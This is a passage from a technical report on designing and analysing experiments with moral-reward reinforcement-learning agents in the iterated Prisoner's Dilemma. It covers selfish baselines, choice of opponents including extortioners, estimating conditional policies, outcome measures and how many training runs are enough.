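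The experimenter should repeat the check at several discount factors, with at least one on each side of the threshold. On 4-3-2-1, the values of cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat differ by 2γ − 1. Discount factors of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 give differences of −1, −0.4 and 0.8 (computed here), so the agent should defect at the first two and cooperate at the third. A discount factor of 0.55 would give a difference of only 0.1. If the agent defects at all three, its training may be too short or the program may not be using the discount factor, and the experimenter should inspect the Q-table before adding a moral reward.

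Several exploration schedules are also necessary. A reasonable set would be the 2023 schedule, constant exploration at 5%, and a schedule that falls from 100% to zero over 50,000 rounds instead of 10,000. If the third gives a different result from the first, the shorter training was insufficient. Running each combination of three schedules and three discount factors 100 times takes 900 runs per opponent. At 50,000 rounds per run, the total is at most 45 million rounds, which is manageable for an agent with eight Q-values.

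An agent that still fails can restart with optimistic Q-values. With γ = 0.9 and a highest payoff of 4, no policy can be worth more than 40. Starting every entry at 40 gives an untried move a value at least as high as a familiar one, so the agent keeps testing both. If this changes its final strategy, the original baseline reflected its starting values as well as its reward. Pairs of selfish learners also need a longer run, because they have no single known best reply to learn and cooperation between them can take a million rounds to appear.

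The moral agent should then be trained with the same discount factors, schedules, starting values and training lengths as the selfish agent. If it and a competent selfish agent both cooperate with tit-for-tat at γ = 0.9, the moral reward has made no visible difference against that opponent. At γ = 0.3 the selfish agent should defect, so cooperation by the moral agent would be evidence that the moral reward has an effect.

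## Choosing the opponents

An agent can learn only from the states it visits, and the opponent helps determine which ones it visits. A Q-learner that trains against a constant cooperator almost never visits the states that follow an opponent's defection, so its Q-values for those states stay at or near zero. If it later meets a defector, its first moves are close to arbitrary. The choice of opponents therefore limits what an experimenter can conclude about a moral reward, however well the agent learns.

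### What each fixed opponent reveals

| Opponent | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Does the agent exploit a partner that never retaliates? |
| Always defect | Does the agent protect itself? |
| Tit-for-tat | Does the agent respond to retaliation? |
| Random | What does the agent do in every state? |

An opponent that always cooperates gives the clearest comparison with the selfish baseline. A selfish agent should defect against it at any discount factor, so if a well-trained agent cooperates, self-interest cannot be the reason. However, as the earlier predictions showed, results against this opponent cannot be used to tell the moral rewards apart.

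An agent loses a point in every round that it cooperates with a constant defector, and nothing it does will change the defector's behaviour. An agent that keeps cooperating anyway will let anyone exploit it.

Cooperation with tit-for-tat is harder to interpret, because a selfish agent should also cooperate once the discount factor exceeds 1/2 under the 4-3-2-1 payoffs. Even then, the experimenter can learn something by forcing the agent to defect once and watching whether it returns to cooperation after the punishment.

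A random opponent cooperates and defects throughout training, so the agent keeps learning how to respond to each move. Because the opponent's last move does not predict its next one, the game points give the agent no reason to respond differently to cooperation and defection. If the agent consistently responds differently, the moral reward is the likely cause.

### The moral agents against fixed opponents

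In 2023, Tennant and colleagues tested their agents against all four opponents before letting the agents learn against each other. The selfish agent defected against every opponent, including tit-for-tat. The utilitarian, kindness, mixed and equality agents learned to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperated. Against the other three opponents, the moral agents made different choices from one another in the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

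| Agent | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, kindness, mixed | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Norm penalty | Defects in half the runs | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Equality | Defects | Ends in mutual defection in half the runs | Plays randomly |

The utilitarian, kindness and mixed agents let the constant defector exploit them because, as calculated earlier, each receives a higher reward for cooperating with a defector than for defecting.

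The equality agent defends itself because mutual defection is perfectly equal. The same formula explains its result with tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so the agent can match it by repeating that move. Whether it repeats cooperation or defection, it receives the full reward of 1 in every round. An agent that has learned this will keep repeating its last exploratory move. Exploratory moves are equally likely to be cooperation or defection, so about half the runs should end in mutual defection (derived here), and half did.

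Against the random opponent, the equality agent has no reason to favour either move, so its choice depends on small random differences between its estimates. It cooperates about half the time, so the opponent exploits it in about a quarter of rounds, compared with half for an agent that always cooperates (computed here).

The norm-penalty agent's results are more puzzling. Tennant and colleagues explain that its reward allows it to play randomly against a defector, which fits the tie described earlier, where both moves are worth zero after an opponent defects. But the same tie should arise with any opponent that has just defected. The agent cooperated with the random opponent, and it cooperated in every run against the selfish learner, which by the end defects as reliably as a constant defector. No single tie-breaking rule, applied to the published update with starting values of zero, gives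 both half defection against one defector and none against the other (derived here). Something besides the reward must differ between the two sets of runs, perhaps how the program chose between equal values. Until somebody checks the code, the 50% defection rate should not count as evidence that the norm penalty partly protects an agent.

### The moral agents against learners

When both players learned, the Prisoner's Dilemma runs ended as follows. "Cooperative types" here means the utilitarian, norm-penalty, kindness and mixed agents.

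| Pair | Outcome in the last round |
|---|---|
| Two cooperative types | Mutual cooperation in every run |
| Selfish and a cooperative type | The selfish agent exploits the other in every run |
| Selfish and equality | Mutual defection in every run |
| Two equality agents | Mutual defection in half the runs |
| Equality and a cooperative type | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

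The first two results both occur because the cooperative types learned to cooperate whatever the partner did. This works perfectly with another cooperator but lets a selfish agent exploit them. The equality agent matched the selfish agent's defection, which earns it the full reward. Two equality agents receive the full reward from either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so their results split evenly between the two.

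Longer training ended the exploitation of the utilitarian, norm-penalty and kindness partners, because an equality agent facing a steady cooperator gets a higher reward by cooperating. But two equality agents that have settled on mutual defection each get a reward of 1, which neither can improve on however long they train.

Tennant and colleagues looked at the equality agent's last 20 moves against a utilitarian partner. The agent always defected in 9% of runs and switched between cooperating and defecting in 11%. In the final round alone, the switching agents would be defecting about half the time, so a count of that round would show defection in about 15% of runs (computed here), close to the reported exploitation.

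The cooperative types were also not equally reliable. With exploration held at 5% throughout, pairs of norm-penalty agents and pairs of kindness agents still learned to cooperate, but pairs of utilitarian agents reached each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of runs. Tennant and colleagues found that early experience strongly affected which outcome a pair reached. This may be because the utilitarian formula gives an agent at least 4 for any move, so whichever move it tries first soon looks better than the untried one. Defection earns the kindness agent nothing, and it earns the norm-penalty agent either nothing or a penalty, so neither should develop an early preference for it.

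The selfish learner in this design was hardly different from a constant defector, because it defected against everyone. A selfish learner that had found its best replies would be a better opponent. With a discount factor of 0.9, it should cooperate with a partner that retaliates and exploit one that does not, so its behaviour would show whether the moral agent's policy can be exploited.

### How the other entrants decide a ranking

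Many researchers judge a strategy by its score against a set of others, a method that Axelrod's tournaments made popular. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, re-examined the scores from his first tournament. Fourteen invited programs and a random one each played 200 rounds of the 5-3-1-0 game against every program, including a copy of themselves. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. Tit-for-tat won with an average score of 504. It won again in the second tournament, which had 63 programs and no fixed number of rounds.

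The top eight programs in the first tournament were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. They scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended on their games against the remaining programs. Two of those programs, Downing and Graaskamp, had most of the influence, and Axelrod called them kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each, and no other nice program did nearly as well against both.

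Without those two programs, tit-for-tat's average score falls from 504 to 490, while the other seven nice programs each average between 504 and 515 (recalculated here from the published table). Tit-for-tat drops from first place to eighth, last among the nice programs.

Rapoport and colleagues changed the format instead. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these tournaments, while two other nice programs won 30.0% and 24.8%. In a tournament of the eight nice programs alone, tit-for-tat tied for last.

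Larger collections of opponents have not produced a universal winner either. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports 45,600 tournaments between random groups of 3 to 195 strategies, some with random errors or an uncertain ending. No strategy did well in all of these conditions, and earlier tournament winners were no longer among the best. Strategies did best when their rate of cooperation was close to the tournament average. The same policy of cooperating 90% of the time could therefore make a moral agent look successful among cooperative opponents and foolish among aggressive ones.

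The opponents matter during training too. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies to score well against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies all won standard tournaments, but against the same opponents they had trained against. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that too little variety in training may explain why former winners struggle against new strategies. An experimenter who tests a moral agent only against its training opponents cannot rule out the same problem.

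### Extortionate opponents

An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but keeps the larger share of the benefit. Such strategies come from a result that Press and Dyson published in 2012. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* summarises it: a player that remembers only the last round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate case, the relationship is

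(extortioner's average − P) = χ × (opponent's average − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ (chi) is greater than 1. If χ = 2, the extortioner gains twice as much above P as its opponent does.

On the 4-3-2-1 matrix, a simple rule achieves χ = 2. It cooperates with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and always defects after the opponent defects. This is tit-for-tat, except that it defects after a fifth of the opponent's cooperative moves, on average.

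To see why it works, let a be the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates. In the long run the extortioner cooperates in 0.8a of rounds. In this matrix, each act of cooperation costs the player one point and gives the other player two, starting from the 2 points of mutual defection. The two averages are therefore

- extortioner: 2 − 0.8a + 2a = 2 + 1.2a
- opponent: 2 − a + 1.6a = 2 + 0.6a

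The extortioner's surplus is twice the opponent's, whatever the opponent plays. The table lists values computed for this report by applying these formulas to several opponents.

| Opponent's strategy | Cooperation rate | Opponent's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Random | 50% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 36% | 2.21 | 2.43 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2 | 2 |
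| Always defect | 0% | 2 | 2 |

Against the extortioner, a learner that cooperates loses one point now and gains an average of 1.6 points in the next round. A selfish learner with a discount factor above 0.625 should therefore always cooperate, even though the extortioner will exploit it in every fifth round. Below 0.625 it should always defect.

The extortioner is a revealing opponent for a moral agent because some moral rewards favor defecting against it. A utilitarian or kindness agent should cooperate, just like the patient selfish agent, but an equality agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should defect. If the equality agent always cooperates, its moves match the extortioner's in 80% of rounds, which gives it 0.88 per round and a discounted total of 8.8. If it starts defecting, it receives an average of 0.52 in the first round and 1 in every round after that, for a total of 9.52. It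 should prefer defection at any discount factor above 0.75 (all figures computed here). At 0.9, the selfish agent therefore cooperates and the equality agent defects, the reverse of what most people would expect, so an experimenter who equated morality with cooperation would misjudge both.

People also tend to resist extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues in which computers played extortionate or generous strategies against human subjects. The subjects cooperated with the extortionate programs only half as often as with the generous ones, and the generous programs earned more. A learner maximising its own points does not resist this way, so an extortioner is a hard opponent for it.

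According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), two extortioners hold each other to a surplus of zero, so the strategy does worse as it spreads and can become established only in very small populations. According to *The Art of War*, some strategies of the Press–Dyson type did very well in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, although later work found them unstable in evolving populations. Glynatsi and colleagues found that such strategies usually do poorly in large tournaments. These are good reasons not to expect many extortioners in a population, but an extortioner is still just as useful as a test because the experimenter needs only one.

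### A population of moral and antisocial agents

In a pairwise test the experimenter decides who plays whom. The 2024 study by Tennant and colleagues let the agents decide. Each of its nine populations had 16 agents: eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Besides the selfish type, there were four pro-social types (utilitarian, norm-penalty, equality and kindness) and an antisocial counterpart of each:

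- the anti-utilitarian receives the sum of the payoffs with a minus sign;
- the malicious norm agent receives 5 for defecting against someone who last cooperated;
- the inequality agent receives more the further apart the payoffs are;
- the aggressive agent receives 5 for any defection.

A run lasted 30,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent looked at the latest move of all the others, picked one partner and played one round of the 4-3-1-0 game with it. Each episode therefore had 16 games, and an agent played the one it started plus any for which others picked it. Each agent used one neural network to choose partners and another to choose moves, both trained with a discount factor of 0.99. The results for each population are averages over 20 runs.

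Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, at about 70% by the end. With a norm-penalty majority, it fell early and settled at 60%. An equality majority produced less cooperation than any other pro-social majority, and an anti-utilitarian majority produced the least.

Most of the variation could come from the mix of agents in the population rather than from one type influencing another. With a utilitarian, kindness or norm-penalty majority, ten of the 16 agents have a reward that favours or permits constant cooperation. If those ten always cooperated, the other six always defected and all played equally often, the cooperation rate would be 62.5% (computed here), near the reported 60–70%. The norm-penalty agents' preference for defecting partners, described earlier, can explain some of the remaining difference, because it brought those defectors into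 more games.

The selfish agent provides better evidence of influence, since its reward is the same in every population. It mostly defected in seven of the nine populations. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to 10% in the second half of training. With an equality majority, it ended up cooperating in nearly 40% of its games.

Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time in that population. But a partner's cooperation rate alone is not a reason to cooperate, because on 4-3-1-0 defecting earns one point more against either move. A selfish agent would gain by cooperating only if that led its partners to cooperate more later. Equality agents try to match their partner's move and can see its previous one, so they might cooperate more with players that have just cooperated. If this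 raised their cooperation by more than about 34 percentage points, a selfish agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would gain by cooperating (computed here).

The selfish agent probably could not have learned this. In the published algorithm, the next state an agent records after a game is the move its opponent has just made, which does not depend on the agent's own simultaneous move. The update therefore cannot directly connect cooperating now with better treatment by the next partner. It also averages over the games an agent plays in an episode, so it gives no direct credit for being chosen more often. Tennant and colleagues suggest being chosen more often as a reason why selfish agents elsewhere still cooperated occasionally.

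Correlation during learning is another possible explanation. During a cooperative spell, a selfish agent would meet partners that had just seen it cooperate, so it might often earn 3 points for cooperating. During a defecting spell, it might often earn 1 point for defecting. The network learns only from the latest episode, so it could learn this pattern as if it were the effect of its own move. This hypothesis would be easy to test by replacing the eight equality agents with agents that cooperate at random 40% of the time. If the selfish agent still cooperated nearly 40% of the time, the equality agents' responses to its behaviour could not be the cause.

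Pro-social agents generally earned fewer game points than selfish and antisocial ones, and the norm-penalty agents earned the fewest. Anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents did especially well in populations where norm-penalty agents were the majority. The norm-penalty agents sought them out as partners and then cooperated with them.

### Do cooperative rewards create easy victims?

The case for cooperative rewards is based on games between agents that have them. In the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, any two of the four cooperative types ended on 3 points each, while two selfish agents ended on 2. The cooperative types also did better than the equality agents on joint points, the lower player's points and even equality, which the equality agents were rewarded for.

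The objection is that these agents do well only when sheltered from defectors. Suppose a share m of the opponents always cooperate and the rest always defect. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the long-run averages, calculated for this report, are as follows.

| Strategy | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 + 2m |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 + m |
| Always defect | 2 + 2m |

The defector comes out ahead at every value of m above zero, and its advantage over tit-for-tat grows with the number of unconditional cooperators. Defectors therefore seem to succeed by exploiting these cooperators. If the cooperators played tit-for-tat instead, a defector would average about 2, while a tit-for-tat player would still get 2 + m.

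If the opponent will defect in any case, a utilitarian agent does not fail by letting itself be exploited, since cooperating earns the pair 5 points instead of 4. This changes if the opponent can learn. A patient selfish learner should exploit an unconditional cooperator, for a joint total of 5, but cooperate with a partner that retaliates, for a joint total of 6. Unconditional cooperation then loses the pair a point per round, which is a failure by the utilitarian's own standard. Part of the problem is that an ordinary Q-learner ignores its own influence on what the opponent learns.

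*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) supports this argument with an experiment in a game where players collect coins. The experiment paired selfish neural-network learners with a "teacher" that followed a fixed policy. The learners exploited a teacher that always cooperated. When the teacher used amTFT, a version of tit-for-tat for games with many steps, the learners learned to cooperate, and both players earned more in the long run. Defectors could not exploit amTFT.

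Researchers have proposed or tried several remedies within the reward itself.

One way to protect the mixed agent from exploitation is to give the equality virtue more weight. Weights above 0.8 end the exploitation, but Tennant and colleagues found that the mixed agent then behaved essentially like a pure equality agent. It also took on the equality agent's habit of mutual defection with its own kind.

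They also suggest combining moral and selfish objectives. According to the earlier predictions, adding a norm penalty of 5 to the game points with the 4-3-2-1 payoffs should produce an agent that cooperates with a constant cooperator and defects against a constant defector. The penalty alone gives the agent no reason to defect against a defector, but the game points do. This looks like the most promising proposal, although the size of the penalty has to suit the payoffs.

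A norm of punishing defectors is a third option, which Tennant and colleagues left for later work. One version deducts 5 whenever the agent's move differs from the opponent's previous move. The agent can always avoid the deduction by copying that move, so it should learn tit-for-tat at any discount factor, with no ties (derived here). After a single accidental defection, two such agents would take turns exploiting each other, as tit-for-tat players usually do, and average 2.5 points instead of 3. Because this reward specifies the move in every state, the charge of circularity fully applies.

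Partner choice could protect cooperative agents without changing how they play, if they learned to avoid defectors. In the 2024 results, however, when most agents were selfish, many of the rest chose selfish partners about as often as any others, and the norm-penalty agents preferred defectors. The same reward trains both partner choice and moves, so a reward that ignores an agent's own losses will not teach it to avoid defectors.

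### A minimum set of opponents

The following set covers the cases above with eight opponents. The agent never trains against the last two.

| Opponent | Use | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Training | Separates moral from selfish agents |
| Always defect | Training | Separates agents that defend themselves from those that do not |
| Tit-for-tat | Training | Tests the response to retaliation |
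| Random | Training | Keeps both of the opponent's moves in view |
| Selfish learner | Training | Shows whether a learner comes to exploit the agent |
| Copy of the agent | Training | Shows whether the reward works among its own kind |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Held out | Exposes agents that never defect |
| Extortioner with χ = 2 | Held out | Separates policies that look alike in mutual cooperation |

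The selfish learner should first pass the best-reply checks for the baseline, or it will probably be just another constant defector. The training opponents need separate runs. An agent that sees only the last pair of moves cannot tell which opponent it is facing, so training on a mixture would teach it a compromise, and the predictions for single opponents would no longer apply. With 100 runs per pairing and 50,000 rounds per run, the six training opponents require 1,100 runs for one moral agent and the selfish baseline together, or 55 million rounds. (For the baseline, the selfish learner and the copy are the same opponent.)

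For the held-out tests, the experimenter stops the learning, turns off exploration and lets each trained policy play the two new opponents. The experimenter should repeat each match from all four possible previous rounds. Win-stay-lose-shift keeps exploiting an unconditional cooperator once it has done so, and starting only from mutual cooperation would hide this. Policies from the runs against a constant cooperator or a constant defector will have untrained entries for some of these states, and the experimenter should report those separately.

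The held-out results measure how well a learned policy transfers to a new partner, not what the reward favours. For instance, a utilitarian agent trained against tit-for-tat may fail to correct a defecting win-stay-lose-shift player only because it had no chance to learn how. To find out whether the reward favours the correction, the experimenter has to train a new agent against win-stay-lose-shift and compare the two agents.

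Some published tests use fewer opponents. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) pairs language models only with constant cooperators, constant defectors and each other, so no opponent retaliates by a known rule. With any set of opponents, the experimenter should choose which ones to hold out and write down the predictions for them before training begins. An opponent that has influenced the choice of penalty, weight or training length is no longer held out.

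## Measuring whether the strategy has changed

An agent's cooperation rate is the easiest thing to measure in these experiments, but it depends on the opponent as well as the agent, and very different strategies can produce the same rate. To find out whether a moral reward has changed an agent's strategy, an experimenter has to know what the agent would do after every outcome, including those that seldom occur in ordinary play.

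### Four strategies with the same cooperation rate

Here are four of the named strategies as conditional policies. The numbers are the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move first:

- always cooperate: 1, 1, 1, 1
- tit-for-tat: 1, 0, 1, 0
- grim trigger: 1, 0, 0, 0
- win-stay-lose-shift: 1, 0, 0, 1

All four strategies cooperate on the first move and have a 1 in the first position, so each cooperates 100% of the time with a copy of itself, and its other three probabilities never affect play in those games.

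A constant defector makes some of those probabilities matter. The payoffs below are for the 4-3-2-1 matrix and were computed here.

| Strategy | Moves against a constant defector | Long-run points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates every time | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates once, then defects | 2 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates once, then defects | 2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Alternates | 1.5 |

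Tit-for-tat and grim trigger still look the same against a constant defector, because they differ only after DC and that opponent never cooperates. An opponent that defects once and then always cooperates would distinguish them. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and earns 3 points per round, while grim trigger keeps defecting and earns 4.

### Adding occasional errors

Errors also reveal differences between the strategies, even when each plays only against a copy of itself. Suppose each player makes the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time. If both players react only to the last round, their game is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) explains that the chain has a four-by-four table of transition probabilities, from which one can calculate the long-run share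 of rounds in each state.

The opponent sees every round with the moves reversed. After CD, the agent uses its second probability, and the opponent, who sees DC, uses its third. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) shows this swap in a table. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have the following transition probabilities (computed for this report).

| Current round | Next: CC | Next: CD | Next: DC | Next: DD |
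|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 98.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| CD | 0.99% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 0.99% |
| DC | 0.99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| DD | 0.01% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 98.01% |

After a single error, the players take turns exploiting each other until somebody makes another error. That error is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start mutual defection, which also lasts until the next error.

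Every column of the table adds up to 100%. So if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each state, and each player cooperates in 50% of rounds. Making errors rarer only slows the approach to 50%. With a 1% error rate, the cooperation rate falls to about 57% by the hundredth round (computed here).

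The same calculation for all four strategies gives these long-run results on 4-3-2-1.

| Strategy, playing its own copy | Cooperation without errors | Cooperation with 1% errors | Points per round with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 99% | 2.99 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 100% | 97% | 2.97 |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 50% | 2.50 |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 1.5% | 2.01 |

Exploration has the same effect as these errors. If an experimenter measures cooperation while the agents are still exploring, a low rate may come from an unforgiving strategy rather than a selfish one.

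### Estimating the conditional policy

The experimenter should stop the learning and turn off exploration, then place the agent in each of the four states and record its move. Watching ordinary play works poorly because some states rarely occur. For example, two unconditional cooperators who each make errors 1% of the time would reach mutual defection only about once in 10,000 rounds (computed here), so the record would contain almost no evidence about the fourth probability, which governs the agent's move after mutual defection.

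For a Q-learner, the experimenter can read the policy from the table of Q-values. The values are also worth reporting because they show ties and entries that the agent hardly ever updated. An agent that randomises needs repeated trials, about 385 per state to estimate a probability near one half to within 5 percentage points (computed here). If the experimenter cannot set the state directly, the opponent can probe the agent with random moves. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) describes a player that does this for a fixed number of rounds to learn its opponent's four probabilities.

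Combining states can hide a strategy. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* plots the agent's move against only the opponent's last move, giving two probabilities instead of four. These are enough to show tit-for-tat, but against a random opponent, win-stay-lose-shift cooperates half the time whether the opponent last cooperated or defected, so it looks the same as a player that chooses at random (derived here).

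Averaging over runs can hide the strategies that agents learned. If half the runs produce constant cooperators and the other half constant defectors, the average probability of cooperating is 0.5 in every state, although no agent plays randomly. It is better to count how many runs ended in each policy.

The experimenter then compares these counts with the selfish baseline's. Agents with different rewards can learn the same policy. For example, a patient selfish agent and a utilitarian agent should both learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. To tell their rewards apart, the experimenter has to train new copies of both agents against an opponent for which the rewards favour different moves, such as a constant cooperator.

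Finally, the frozen agent should play the held-out opponents. If it reacts only to the last round, the Markov chain already predicts its long-run score against any opponent that does the same, so a different score probably means a programming error. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* cites Press and Dyson's result that, against a player with a short memory, a player with a longer one gets the same score as some short-memory strategy would. So if the agent has a longer memory, four probabilities can still account for its score against one opponent that reacts only to the last round, but a different opponent may require different probabilities. If the estimates change with the opponent, the experimenter should conclude that the agent uses more than the last round.

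### Outcome measures and moral regret

The conditional policy describes what the agent does, while outcome measures describe the results for both players. In 2023, Tennant and colleagues used three outcome measures, each summed over all 10,000 rounds: collective payoff (the two players' combined points), equality (the equality reward, from 0 to 1) and lowest payoff (the lower of the two players' points in that round). The values per round on 4-3-2-1, computed for this report, are as follows.

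| Pattern of play | Collective payoff | Equality | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Mutual defection | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| One player always exploits the other | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The players exploit each other in turn | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Collective payoff doesn't show how the points are divided. If a utilitarian agent replaces one of two selfish agents, the total rises from 4 to 5, but the utilitarian gets 1 point where the agent it replaced got 2. Equality is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Because Tennant and colleagues calculate equality and lowest payoff separately for each round, two players who take turns exploiting each other score as low on both measures as a pair in which one player always exploits the other, even though the players who take turns average 2.5 points each. Calculating both measures from the players' final totals as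 well would show the difference.

Totals over a whole training run include the random moves agents make while exploring, which are about half of all moves under the 2023 schedule. Two agents that otherwise always cooperate would together earn 5.5 points per round on average, and two that otherwise always defect would earn 4.5 (computed here). This 1-point gap is half the 2-point gap between the strategies once exploration stops.

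*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* defines moral regret as the highest moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the agent received. An agent with zero regret has done as well as possible by that moral standard, but it may not have learned the standard. For example, an agent that always cooperates has zero regret under the norm against defecting on a cooperator, whatever reward it was trained on. This is why the study's utilitarian language model did about as well on that norm as the model trained on it.

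Norm regret also depends on how often the opponent gives the agent a chance to break the norm. A constant defector has no regret against another constant defector after the first round, because its opponent never cooperates. Against a random opponent, it breaks the norm in half of all rounds, so a penalty of 5 gives an average regret of 2.5 per round (computed here). Experimenters should therefore report the number of chances to break the norm alongside the regret. Another useful measure is the agent's cooperation rate after the opponent cooperates minus its rate after the opponent defects, which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for an unconditional cooperator.

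For the utilitarian reward, "attainable" needs a precise definition. An unconditional cooperator facing a random opponent on 4-3-2-1 averages 5.5 per round. Its regret is 0.5 per round relative to the best cell of the matrix, which is worth 6, but zero relative to the most that any agent could get from this opponent.

### How many runs are enough

If a moral agent learns to cooperate in five runs out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate extends from about 48% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 47.8% would still succeed in all five runs 2.5% of the time. The exact method used here and the Wilson interval, a common approximation, give these lower bounds (computed here).

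| Result | Exact lower bound | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% | 57% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 84% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% | 93% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% | 96% |

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to estimate the probability that a new training run will succeed. The choice of interval method makes little difference with 50 runs but a considerable difference with five.

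Five runs per agent can still reveal a very large difference. If the moral agent cooperates in all five and the selfish agent in none, a result at least this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time if both had the same true cooperation rate. If the counts are four and one, a result at least that extreme would occur about 21% of the time (both figures computed here with Fisher's exact test).

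For smaller differences, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of runs affects the chance of a false result. (A random seed is the number that fixes a run's random draws, so researchers often say "seeds" for "runs".) With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each agent needs about

n = 16 × (σ / Δ)²

runs, where Δ is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a σ of about 5 percentage points in reinforcement learning on language models. At that level, a 5-point difference needs 16 runs per agent, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference about 99.

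An all-or-nothing outcome, such as whether a run ends in mutual cooperation, is much noisier. Its σ is 50 percentage points when half the runs succeed, so 100 runs per agent are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 20 points, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 (computed here).

The same calculation weakens one of the earlier comparisons from the 2023 control games. In the Stag Hunt, mutual defection rose from 36% of runs for two selfish agents to 48% for two equality agents. With 100 runs each, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 26, so the increase could be chance. The increase in Chicken, from at most 25% to 40%, is better supported, with an interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. Both intervals were computed for this report.

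Studies commonly use fewer runs than this. The review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 as typical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 finding by Agarwal and colleagues that comparing averages from five runs on a set of Atari games produced false positives more than half the time.

Some standard remedies don't suit this game. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs. If all five runs succeeded, every new sample also contains five successes, so the interval includes only 100%. *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking, found bootstrap intervals unreliable with few runs and recommends at least 100 runs for each combination of algorithm and environment. Agarwal and colleagues propose the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the runs before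 averaging. This protects against freak results in video games, but here the unusual runs may be the result of interest. If an equality agent exploits its partner in 18% of runs, the interquartile mean for exploitation is zero (computed here).

### Rounds, runs and missing runs

A hundred runs of 10,000 rounds do not provide a million independent observations, because all the rounds in a run come from the same learning history. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise points out that tests on a trained language model are repeated measurements of one policy, and that only new training runs count as replications.

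Suppose 50 of 100 runs end in permanent mutual defection and the other 50 in permanent mutual cooperation, and the experimenter tests each frozen pair for 10,000 rounds. Treating the rounds as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points for the cooperation rate. The correct figure, based on 100 runs, is 5 points, a hundred times larger (computed here). More test rounds improve the estimate of what each trained pair does, but not of what the reward usually produces. The two players in a run are not independent either, so 100 runs of an agent against its copy yield 100 observations rather than 200.

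Experimenters can learn more from each run by pairing runs that share a seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the same 50 seeds for every version of its agent and averages the differences between runs with matching seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests separate seeds for the agent and its environment, which in this game would mean the agent and its opponent. It also warns against treating the seed as a setting to tune. Choosing the best five of 20 runs would make almost any reward look effective.

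Leaving out failed runs can have a similar effect. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* excluded runs in which training failed because the model never produced a permitted move, which happened in about one in six early runs. The paper discloses this, so readers can allow for it. If five runs succeed and a sixth fails, dropping the failure raises the lower bound on the success rate from 36% (five of six) to 48% (five of five) (computed here). The bias is worse if one reward causes more failures than another. A full account lists every run started for each reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) does much of this by naming the seeds behind each setting, and it scores all 37 runs at the same two training steps instead of picking each run's best step.

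That paper also points out that a small observed difference does not establish equivalence. To claim that a moral reward makes no difference, an experimenter has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

### Connecting the change to the moral term

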